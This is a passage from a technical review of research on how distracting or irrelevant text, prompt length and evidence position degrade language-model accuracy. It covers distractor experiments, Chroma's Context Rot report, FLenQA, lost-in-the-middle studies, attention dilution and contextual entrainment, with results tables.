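| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the original prompt, Llama 3 seemed to gain 53 points from random passages because 73.6% of its replies without them were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores. With the revised prompt, every model scored 0.2 to 2.6 points lower with 14 random passages than with none. With a third wording, Qwen 2.5 gained about two points from random passages, but no other model gained.

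For these models, random passages are nearly harmless when the evidence is next to the question, but they don't help. Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the distractor experiment only under the original conditions, so the 14-point loss from a single distractor may also be partly due to the prompt.

### Whole documents and longer prompts

Newer models lose less accuracy when irrelevant documents are added to the prompt. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) used 270 questions, each with its answer in a single long document, and added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages. The added documents were either on the same topic or drawn at random from the distractors for other questions. Adding four documents more than tripled the length of the prompt, to roughly 90,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

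| Model | Source only | 2 on the same topic | 2 random | 4 on the same topic | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Four documents on the same topic lowered the scores of gpt-5-mini and grok-4.3 by about six points each, and that of gemini-3.5-flash by less than one. Only gpt-5-mini did worse with same-topic documents than with random ones at both sizes, by 3.0 points with two documents and 4.1 with four. Prompt length may explain part of this small gap, because the prompts with same-topic documents were 6% to 11% longer. Each score also comes from a single run.

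A small share of distractors can lower performance almost as much as a large one. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) kept the prompt at 128,000 tokens and varied the share made up of distractors. In three open models, the largest of them Qwen3-Next with 80 billion parameters, performance fell steeply as that share rose to 10%, and further distractors lowered it only a little more. Llama 2's scores in the 2024 experiment fell in much the same way. If this pattern is general, a search filter has to remove nearly all of the distractors to help much, because removing half will gain very little.

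### Chroma's *Context Rot* report

Chroma's *Context Rot*, published on 14 July 2025, tested the combined effect of distractors and input length on 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The term "context rot" was already in use by 18 June, when Willison (2025) quoted it from a comment on the forum Hacker News in which a user complained that output gets worse as a context fills up with distractions and dead ends.

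Chroma sells a retrieval database, so it benefits from evidence that long prompts work badly, as The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results* pointed out. But its code is public, so others can repeat the tests. Chroma presents most results as charts without tables of scores, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

Most of the experiments extend the needle-in-a-haystack test. The haystacks were essays by the investor Paul Graham and research papers about AI. Chroma tested eight prompt lengths, with the needle at 11 positions in each. It used GPT-4.1 to mark the answers after checking that the model agreed with human markers more than 99% of the time.

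In one experiment, Chroma varied how similar the needle was to the question. It measured similarity with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Eight needles written for the essays had similarities to the question between 0.45 and 0.78, where 1 is the maximum. In short prompts, the stronger models found even the least similar needles. Accuracy fell as prompts got longer, and fell faster for needles less similar to the question. The needle's position made no notable difference. Chroma designed this experiment partly because NoLiMa, an earlier benchmark whose needles share few words with the questions, often also required outside knowledge.

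The distractor experiment used a needle that closely resembled the question. The question was what the best writing advice from a college classmate had been, and the needle said to write every week. Chroma wrote four distractors:

- the best advice from a college professor
- the worst advice from the college classmate
- the best advice from a classmate in high school
- advice from the college classmate that the writer no longer considers the best

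Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, and adding all four lowered it further. These effects were larger in longer prompts. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others, and two of the four appeared most often in wrong answers.

The model families failed in different ways. With four distractors, Claude models were the least likely to make up an answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in particular tended to say that they could not find the answer. GPT models gave the most wrong answers, often confidently. Both failures get the same score if only correct answers count, but a confident wrong answer usually does more damage because the user has no warning.

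Chroma also varied the haystack. When it consisted of Graham's essays, which often give writing advice, models found a needle about search software more easily than one about writing. In the research papers, the needle's topic made little difference. Chroma considers two haystacks too few to generalize from. Shuffling the haystack's sentences improved results across all 18 models, though only slightly according to the *Context Rot* project page. The researchers had expected the needle to stand out more in coherent text, and they have no explanation for the opposite result.

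The experiment closest to ordinary use used LongMemEval, a benchmark on remembering past conversations. Chroma gave each model 306 questions in two versions. The full version contained a chat history of about 113,000 tokens, and the focused version contained only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better on the focused version, and the gap was widest for Claude models, mainly because they declined to answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, although the history contained both dates. Reasoning before answering raised scores on both versions but did not close the gap.

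In Chroma's last experiment, models had to copy a text that repeats one word, such as "apple", with a single different word ("apples") somewhere in it. The texts ranged from 25 to 10,000 words. Chroma scored each copy by the number of edits needed to turn it into the original, relative to length. Every model scored lower on longer texts, and the models were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came early. Some copies were too short, and others repeated the word until they reached the output limit. Gemini models began to produce words that were not in the text at around 500 to 750 words. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B wrote unrelated sentences, including one about going to the beach.

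Claude Opus 4 also refused or did not attempt the copying task in 2.89% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 2.55% and Qwen3-8B in 4.21%. Chroma left these cases out of the scores. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on repeated words and GPT-4.1 on the needle test, according to *P6* (Hamel, 2025), notes on a talk by the report's first author, Kelly Hong.

### Which experiments change only the length

Chroma says its experiments hold task difficulty constant while the input gets longer. The needle tests come closest to this, because the needle and the question stay the same while the haystack grows. But Chroma wrote many of the needles to fit the themes of a haystack, so a longer haystack probably also contains more sentences that resemble the needle. The copying task gets harder with length because the model has to write more and keep track of how many identical words it has written. The chat test has only two lengths,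 and the long version contains some distractors as well as irrelevant conversation. The comparison of shuffled and coherent haystacks isolates the effect of sentence order rather than length.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that studies such as Chroma's vary length and content together, and so compares different contents at the same length. Each prompt contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and asks for the code. When the rest of the prompt was neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When the rest was similar statements about secret codes, accuracy was 11% to 21%.

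Most of the loss came from contradictions, statements that gave a different code for the river. Across five small models and prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without a contradiction and 25% to 52% with at least one. Codes for other things had little effect. Liu could not test these other codes alone in longer prompts, because every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction.

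Liu's results and Chroma's are compatible. A model can rule out the code for a different noun by checking a single word, but to rule out Chroma's distractors it has to notice that the advice came from a professor or from high school. Liu's models also had at most three billion parameters and only had to look up a number. Together with *MisleadQA*, these results suggest that a contradiction lowers performance much more than a distractor does when the evidence is also in the prompt, and that neutral text has little effect on simple retrieval.

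### Newer models

Chroma's results are for models available in July 2025, and Chroma acknowledges on its project page that more training may make models more consistent. No one appears to have published a re-run of the whole set on 2026 models. *MUDDLE* examines some of the same questions in newer models, and *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies four open models, including GLM-5.0 and Qwen3.5, as agents in long searches.

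Accuracy fell sharply as the searches got longer. Long before their context windows were full, the models increasingly gave up or gave wrong answers that they described as uncertain. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions, 53.4% of Qwen3.5's searches and 58.2% of GLM-4.7's ended in one of these two ways. Prompting the models to continue lowered both rates by only 0.4 percentage points.

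Hard questions take longer to research, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate. Xia and colleagues compared searches of similar length and found that these failures were generally more common when more of the steps had failed. Failed steps may act as distractors, since they fill the context with text that concerns the question but doesn't answer it. But harder questions probably also produced more failed steps, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the harm the text itself caused.

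## Length and position, separated from relevance

Distractors lower accuracy, and Chroma found that they lower it more in longer prompts. A longer prompt might lower accuracy even when none of the added text resembles the answer. To test this, an experimenter has to keep the question and the evidence the same, add text that neither misleads the model nor contradicts the evidence, and compare accuracy at several lengths. A separate test of the evidence's position has to change only the order of the prompt's parts.

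### One question at five lengths

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, built a set of true-or-false questions called FLenQA. Each question depends on two facts, and each fact opens a paragraph of about 125 tokens. In one example, the facts are that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the question is whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. Other questions ask whether a person is in a room with a certain feature, such as a marble floor, or whether a statement follows from a rule and two facts. There are 100 questions of each type. The names are random, so a model can't know the answers from its training.

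The two paragraphs and the question take up about 250 tokens. To reach 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, Levy and colleagues added one of three kinds of text:

- more copies of the same two paragraphs
- paragraphs from other questions of the same type, leaving out any that mention the same people or things
- text from a collection of books

Lengthening the context with copies of the evidence separates length from density, the share of the context that is evidence. Density stays at 100% while the prompt grows twelvefold, and the model doesn't have to search because the facts are everywhere. If only density mattered, accuracy would stay level.

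Accuracy fell as prompts grew in all five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mistral Medium and Mixtral 8x7B), even when the added text was only copies of the relevant text, although the two GPT models lost less with copies than with irrelevant text. With irrelevant text, average accuracy dropped from 92% on the shortest prompts to 68% at 3,000 tokens. Guessing would score 50%, so the models lost more than half of their margin over chance, in prompts that filled a small part of their context windows. Some of this loss came from replies that there was not enough information to answer, which became more common as prompts grew. Levy and colleagues counted these as wrong. Some models also answered "false" more often as prompts grew.

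Accuracy still fell beyond 500 tokens when the two paragraphs were next to each other, but most models did better than when irrelevant text separated the paragraphs. Accuracy was often highest when the pair came at the end of the prompt.

Text from books usually did more harm than paragraphs from the same task, which goes against the pattern in the distractor experiments. Levy and colleagues had expected the books to be easier to ignore. The similar paragraphs never mention the people in the question, so a model can rule them out by name, which would explain why they did little damage but not why the books did more. The two key paragraphs may be harder to find in a continuous story than among similar paragraphs, which read as a list of facts, but the experiment can't confirm this.

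Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by about the same amount at every length, so accuracy still fell as prompts got longer. The exceptions were GPT-4, which gained more from reasoning as length increased, and Gemini Pro, which did worse with reasoning on the longer prompts. Errors in the written reasoning partly explain the decline. In longer prompts, models more often left out one of the two key facts, and the odds of a wrong answer were about three times as high when they did. They also more often gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not improve it.

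Levy and colleagues also had the models predict the next word of the same texts, a test that developers had used as evidence that their models make use of long inputs. As the texts got longer, the models' predictions improved but their answers to reasoning questions about the texts got worse, with a correlation of −0.95 between the two.

These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reran FLenQA and found that three models trained to reason at length before answering (Phi-4-reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and OpenAI's o3-mini) lost less accuracy on longer inputs than the conventional Phi-4 and GPT-4o. The position of the key facts did not affect the reasoning models. On prompts this short, the decline had largely disappeared in reasoning models within about a year.

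### Whitespace and masked text

A model might fail on a long prompt because it can't find the evidence, or because it finds it but uses it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and accepted only exact copies.

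The tasks were GSM8K school math problems, MMLU multiple-choice questions, HumanEval (writing short programs) and a simple addition task called VarSum. In VarSum, the evidence lists the values of 50 variables, and the model has to add three of them. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are small open models.

With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama still reproduced 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with whitespace, which has no distracting content. The losses were mostly smaller but still reached 48 points for Llama on VarSum and 30 points for Mistral on GSM8K. One example sets x1 to 100, x2 to x1 and x3 to x2 + 46, and asks for x3. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that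 it did not have the value of x2.

Accuracy fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral even when the evidence came directly before the question, with all the whitespace in front of it.

In the last version, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The table shows accuracy in per cent without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens between the evidence and the question.

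| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, masked filler | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Masked tokens receive no attention, so they can't cause the loss by drawing attention away from the evidence. The only remaining difference from the short prompt is the position numbering, which places the question 30,000 positions after the evidence with nothing between them. Du and colleagues connect the loss to earlier research that blames uneven training across positions. The masked prompt is also unlike anything a user would write. Llama lost 50 points on HumanEval with masked filler and only 19.4 with whitespace, which suggests that the gap itself disrupts a small model. The masking test is therefore good evidence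 about distance and position numbering in these two models, but weaker evidence about long prompts in general.

Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every VarSum sum right. On GSM8K, GPT-4o fell from 87.8% to 80.8% while Gemini rose from 83.2% to 89.4%. The results for Claude are hard to interpret. Its MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it presumably declined to answer or replied in a form that the scoring missed. Its VarSum and HumanEval scores are identical at every length, so one of the two rows must be an error.

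Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then answers in a new prompt that contains only that recital and the question. With essays as filler, Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K had fallen from 70.6% to 35.5% at 26,250 tokens, and the remedy raised it to 66.7% at the same length. GPT-4o gained up to four points on the harder of two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark. The remedy needs a model that recites well, and Du and colleagues left the open models out of the RULER test because their recitals failed too often there.

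### More items or more words

Many prompts are long because they contain many items to process. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave sixteen models sets of 2 to 2,000 items, such as film reviews, and asked for an exact total, such as the number of positive reviews. The eight tasks of this kind included sums, language identification and counting a word. Chen and colleagues used only items that every model had handled correctly one at a time.

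On most tasks, success rates stayed above 60% with fewer than 50 items. They dropped noticeably for all models above 200 items, and no model reached 20% with 2,000. GPT-5 had the highest average success rate across all tasks and set sizes at 81.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.3%. Shuffling the items made little difference, so the position of individual items did not cause the drop.

To separate length from the number of items, Chen and colleagues padded each item with repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. The padding raised the average item from about 136 tokens to 326, and a set of 100 items from roughly 14,000 tokens to 33,000. The success rates barely changed. They ran this test only on the cheaper commercial models and the open ones.

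Success correlated more strongly with the number of items (−0.61) than with the length of the prompt (−0.37). Longer prompts tended to have more items, so Chen and colleagues also compared prompts with the same number of items but different lengths. Among these, the correlation between length and success was between −0.05 and 0.12, which could be due to chance.

The scoring alone should cause some decline as the number of items grows. Suppose a model classifies each review correctly 99.5% of the time, and errors never cancel out. It will get the exact total for 61% of sets of 100 reviews, 37% of sets of 200, and fewer than 1% of sets of 1,000. A tiny error rate per item can therefore make scores collapse even if length does no harm. But the models also made mistakes in adding up the items, which this calculation leaves out, and they often gave invalid replies on the largest sets.

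Models seldom warned the user. They gave results for only some of the items in 171 of 4,620 runs, and they suggested splitting the work into batches in only 27 of those.

### Why the results differ

Du and colleagues found large losses with 30,000 tokens of whitespace, whereas Chen and colleagues found almost none with 19,000 tokens of added sentences. The results probably differ mainly because the models did. Du and colleagues got their largest losses from two open models with seven and eight billion parameters, and two of their three commercial models lost little. Chen and colleagues used mostly newer and larger models, some of which reason before answering, and the FLenQA rerun suggests that length affects such models less.

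The filler also differed. Chen and colleagues marked theirs with the words "IRRELEVANT CONTEXT" at both ends and repeated the same sentences every time, which makes it easier to skip than pages from a book. But whitespace is just as easy to skip and still lowered the small models' scores, so the kind of filler can't be the whole explanation.

The number of facts a model has to combine also seems to matter. In FLenQA, models lost more accuracy when the two key paragraphs were apart. Dhara and Sheth found that unrelated segments hurt GPT-4.1 much more on the multi-document questions of HotpotQA than on SQuAD. GPT-4.1-mini showed the same contrast, losing 24.5 points on HotpotQA and only 2.5 on SQuAD. In both models, nearly all of the loss on HotpotQA had occurred by 1,024 tokens.

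Their design may exaggerate this contrast. The 256 tokens they kept for each question surround the answer, but the second fact that a HotpotQA question needs may be in another document, outside that window. The model would then have to supply that fact from memory, and a few hundred tokens of unrelated text could easily change an answer that was partly a guess.

These results would all make sense if length does little harm to a strong model that needs one clearly marked fact, and more harm when the model is weaker or the answer depends on more separate steps. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this directly by varying length and the number of items separately, but they did not try extremely long prompts and their filler was easy to recognize. Repeating their experiment with ordinary prose as filler, on both their models and the two small ones that Du and colleagues used, would show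 whether the models or the filler explain the difference.

### Lost in the middle

The best-known position effect comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The study gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and a search system supplied the rest as distractors.

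For a given number of passages, Liu and colleagues moved only the passage with the answer, from first place to last. The prompt's length and the wording of each passage stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy was due to position.

Accuracy was highest when the answer came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, forming a U-shaped curve. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions could exceed 20 points. The curve also appeared when the distractors were shuffled and the models were told that the order was random, so the models were not simply favoring the top search results.

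Liu and colleagues compared these scores with two others. One is the no-context baseline (which they call "closed-book"), where the model gets the question without any passages. The other is the score when the model gets the question with only the passage that contains the answer.

| Model | No passages | Only the passage with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% |
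| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 83.4% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% |

With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56.1% it got with no passages at all, even though the prompt contained the answer. The instructions may have contributed, because they told the model to answer using only the search results. If it missed the right passage, it was not supposed to fall back on what it already knew, as it could when given no passages.

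The ordinary version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and the version with a context window four times as large had almost the same performance curve on prompts that fitted into both.

To test whether the models could look something up when no understanding was required, Liu and colleagues replaced the passages with lists of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers. The model got the first identifier of one pair and had to return the second. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct still did worst on pairs in the middle. Putting the question both before and after the list nearly eliminated the errors, but doing the same with the Wikipedia passages hardly changed the results.

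The effect limited how much search systems gained from retrieving more passages. When Liu and colleagues gave the models real search results, going from 20 passages to 50 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and one point for Claude-1.3, even though the 50 passages contained answers to more of the questions.

### What newer models do

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they measured the effect in every model and fitted a trend line by release date. They then divided the fitted effect for 30 September 2026 by the effect in the original paper:

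relative effect size = fitted effect in September 2026 ÷ effect in the original paper

A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as the original paper reported, and 0 means it is gone. Queen and Zou call a finding expired when the value is one-fifth or less. For example, if a paper reported a gap of 20 points between the ends and the middle of the prompt, the finding would expire once the fitted gap shrank to four points.

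By this measure, 22 of the 50 findings have expired, including the failure to find facts in the middle of long contexts. Another 17 have weakened, eight persist and three have become stronger. The mid-context result agrees with Chroma's 2025 tests, in which the needle's position made no notable difference.

A finding can meet the threshold for expiring on the trend line while the effect remains strong in some models, and an effect one-fifth as large as before is small but may not be zero. The verdict also concerns only a fact's position in the prompt. A model can find facts equally well everywhere in a long prompt and still answer worse than it would with a short one.

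Papers on older models keep appearing, so the literature makes models look more alike than they are. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) gives the example of an April 2026 paper that draws conclusions about generative AI in general from tests on GPT-4o.

Some disagreements about position effects come from the tests themselves. Gabín, Pérez and Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence?*, re-examined position effects with current models and found that the choice of questions was a major source of variation. A small set of questions can hide or exaggerate an effect of passage order. If a model gets 60% of 100 questions right, the standard error is about five points, so a five-point dip for passages in the middle of the prompt could be chance. With 2,655 questions, as in the 2023 study, the standard error is about one point.

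Gabín, Pérez and Parapar propose choosing the number of questions by drawing many subsets of different sizes and finding the size at which the trend becomes stable. They also re-examined a recent industry study and traced discrepancies to its small range of questions and its use of a language model as judge. When a real search system supplied the passages, the effects of passage order and context size depended heavily on the search quality and the model. A curve from a test in which exactly one passage always holds the answer may therefore not apply to a search system in use.

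### Open models that still show the curve

The U-shaped curve is still easy to find in some open models. In *Make Position Uninformative* (2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues measured it in Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, and in Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used 20 passages, one of which contained the answer, and then trained the models to remove the effect. The table shows Vicuna-7B's accuracy, in percent, by answer position.

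| | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.8 | 53.3 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 63.5 |
| After training | 58.4 | 61.5 | 64.6 | 68.1 | 73.9 |

Ma and colleagues argue that training data can teach a model to prefer certain positions. Let *rⱼ* be the probability that an ideally trained model gives to passage *j* being the one with the answer. They show that

log *rⱼ* = log π(*j*) + log [F₁(*xⱼ*) ÷ F₀,ⱼ(*xⱼ*)] + constant

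Here π(*j*) is how often the training examples had the answer in place *j*. F₁ is the probability of seeing a passage like *xⱼ* if it contains the answer, and F₀,ⱼ is the probability of seeing such a passage in place *j* if it does not contain the answer.

If the training examples put the answer in every place equally often and shuffle the other passages, position doesn't help identify the right passage, and the ideal model ignores order. Search systems, however, put the closest matches first. Wrong passages near the top therefore also tend to look like answers, which makes looking like an answer weaker evidence there. Suppose that 60% of right passages have a certain look, as do 30% of the wrong passages in first place and 5% of those in fifteenth. The look is then 2 times as common among right passages as among wrong ones in first place, and 12 times as common in fifteenth. A model trained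 on such examples learns to give that look less weight near the top of the list.

Shuffling the passages during training made accuracy depend less on the answer's position in an experiment by Ma and colleagues. After they trained Vicuna-7B on correct answers with the passages in search order, its accuracy was 53.3% when the answer came first and 67.5% when it came last. After training on shuffled passages, its accuracy was 62.2% with the answer first and 65.3% with it last.

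Their own method also shuffles the passages, but it trains the model to reproduce the answer it gives when it sees only the right passage. For Vicuna-7B this took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes on one GPU. Accuracy in the worst position rose from 51.3% to 58.4%, and it rose in all twelve comparisons across the six models. Vicuna-7B's accuracy no longer follows a U shape, but it still depends on position, rising as the right passage moves towards the end of the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B improved in every position. If a short round of training can do this for old models, developers of newer ones may have reduced the effect in a similar way, perhaps unintentionally.

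Distance may also make it harder for a small model to use the evidence. Most current models encode position by rotating pairs of numbers inside the network, some faster than others, and a pair stops giving a clear signal of distance once it has turned full circle. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 64 pairs. About 53 of them still give a clear signal at a distance of 100 tokens, but only about 30 do at 32,000.

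The method in that paper changes the position numbers so that relevant sentences count as closer to the question, without changing any text. On the NoLiMa needle test, average accuracy over prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens rose from 28.5% to 46.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 18.6% to 35.6% for Granite-3.3-8B. These averages are not broken down by the position of the needle, so they are better evidence about distance than about the U-shaped curve. The method also has to estimate which sentences are relevant, and it blurs the word order of the rest, which may help by making irrelevant text easier to ignore. On two ordinary question-answering tasks from RULER, the effect on accuracy across four open models ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.6.

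## How irrelevant text interferes inside the model

The experiments described so far changed the prompt and checked whether the answers changed. With open models, researchers can also record what each part of the network does with the added text, switch parts off and see whether the right answer returns. The simplest explanation from this work is that irrelevant text takes attention away from the evidence.

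### Attention dilution

An attention head's weights come from scores for how well each token matches what the head is looking for. A function called softmax turns the scores into the weights. If the evidence is a single token with score *s*, its weight is

weight on the evidence = eˢ ÷ (eˢ + the sum of e^(score) over all the other tokens)

Suppose the evidence scores 5 and each of *N* other tokens scores 0. Since e⁵ is about 148 and e⁰ is 1, the evidence's weight is about 148 ÷ (148 + *N*).

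| Other tokens | Weight on the evidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 |

At 10,000 tokens, the evidence still has by far the highest score but gets under 2% of the head's attention weight, an effect called attention dilution. The other tokens' scores matter even more than their number, because one competitor that also scores 5 takes as much weight as about 148 tokens that score 0. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) proves more generally that the attention on useful tokens shrinks towards zero as more distractors score nearly as high.

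Dilution alone doesn't predict accuracy, because the scores in the example are made up and training can make the gap between the evidence's score and the others much larger. If the evidence scored 10 instead of 5, its weight among 10,000 other tokens would be 0.69. A model also has many attention heads (1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B), and not all of them need to attend to the evidence. Even a small weight may be enough if nothing else in the context supports a different answer.

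Liu tested the link by recording how much attention eight heads sent to the statement with the right code in 126,473 trials with secret codes. The logarithm of the inverse of this attention weight explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much support the right code lost, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the prompt's length explained only 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss of support stayed near zero until the weight fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. A threshold like this would explain how a model can tolerate some dilution without visible effect. But Liu did not change the attention to test whether that changed the loss, and in prompts without a contradictory code the weight explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, so the measure mostly tracks the damage done by contradictions.

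Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did change the attention in *DySCO*. Their test task lists the links of a network and asks for the path between two points, so the model has to find the right link at each step. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20% as the list grew to 32,000 tokens. A group of retrieval heads, 1% to 2% of all heads, still ranked the right link among the top 5% at most steps, but the attention on it dropped sharply. They then used these heads to pick out relevant tokens and raised those tokens' attention scores in every head while the model wrote its answer. This improved results on two long-context benchmarks by a relative 25% at most, at 128,000 tokens. The models had apparently located much of the evidence but given it too little weight.

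The longest test of dilution, in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), goes up to about a million tokens. The researchers trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to read a collection of documents and write the code number of the one that answers a question. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000. For comparison, they trained an embedding search on the same base model. It compares the question with each document separately, so dilution across documents can't affect it. The table shows results on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. The second column shows the right document's share of the output of the 20th of 28 attention layers.

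| Documents | Right document's share | BlockSearch accuracy (%) | Embedding search accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8 | 52.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8 | 38.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, so a blend of the other documents replaced the information from the right one. Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the collapse to dilution, but the embedding search also lost 75 points. The full collection contains 24 close matches for each question and the smallest contains hardly any, so the larger collections are also harder to search. On MS MARCO, dilution can explain only the gap between the last two columns. It explains much more on HotpotQA, where the embedding search fell from 99.0% to 79.5% and BlockSearch from 97.0% to 0.5%.

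Two fixes support the diagnosis. Limiting the later layers to the 256 documents the model scored highest raised BlockSearch's score from 0.5% to 78.5% on HotpotQA with 10,000 documents. Multiplying all attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, which sharpens the weights, raised the score to 56.8%. Google's Gemini-3-flash, without special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on MS MARCO. Its final score is close to that of the embedding search, so the harder choice among documents may account for most of its decline.

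### Contextual entrainment

Irrelevant text can reduce the weight a model gives to the evidence (dilution), and it can also add its own words to the answer. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that a model is more likely to produce a token next if that token has already appeared in the context, whether or not it is relevant to the question. They call this contextual entrainment.

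One experiment put a short context before a factual question. For example, a question about the colour of a mango's flesh might follow a sentence about bananas, a sentence about the capital of Canada, or the single word "Promotion". Each context raised the logit of a word it contained ("white", "Ottawa" and "Promotion" respectively). This effect, called entrainment, appeared in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, and was stronger for false statements than for true ones. Unlike the better-known copying in which a model continues an earlier token sequence after seeing its start again, entrainment needs no repeated cue.

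The copied word typically became 10 to 100 times more probable, but its initial probability was only 0.001% to 0.1%, so most such words were still unlikely answers. Related sentences sometimes helped. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football", but adding a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia shifted its preference to "Spanish".

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached an on-off switch to each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the logits of the right word and the copied word while turning off as few heads as possible. This method selected 36 heads (3.5%) for questions about capital cities and between 30 and 110 for other kinds of fact. The table shows the averages on test questions about capital cities.

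| | All heads on, no context | All heads on, with context | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right word | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the copied word | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Rank of the copied word | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

With the heads turned off, the context hardly raised the copied word's logit, and performance on other tasks, such as translation and correcting spelling, fell by at most about three points. On average, the right word still ranked first in all four conditions, so entrainment changed the model's internal preferences without changing its answer. Entrainment should matter more when the model is less certain, because a smaller increase in the copied word's logit can then put that word ahead.

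Niu and colleagues concluded that each kind of fact has its own entrainment heads. But Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched across 19 kinds of relation in the same model and found that a shared group of heads accounts for most of the effect. They scored each set of heads by how much of the harm was undone when it was switched off, with 1 meaning all of it. A score above 1 means that the model preferred the right word more strongly than it did without any context. A single set of 80 heads used for every relation scored 1.46, slightly above the 1.40 for sets chosen separately for each relation. Heads that rarely recurred in the separate searches scored 0.08.

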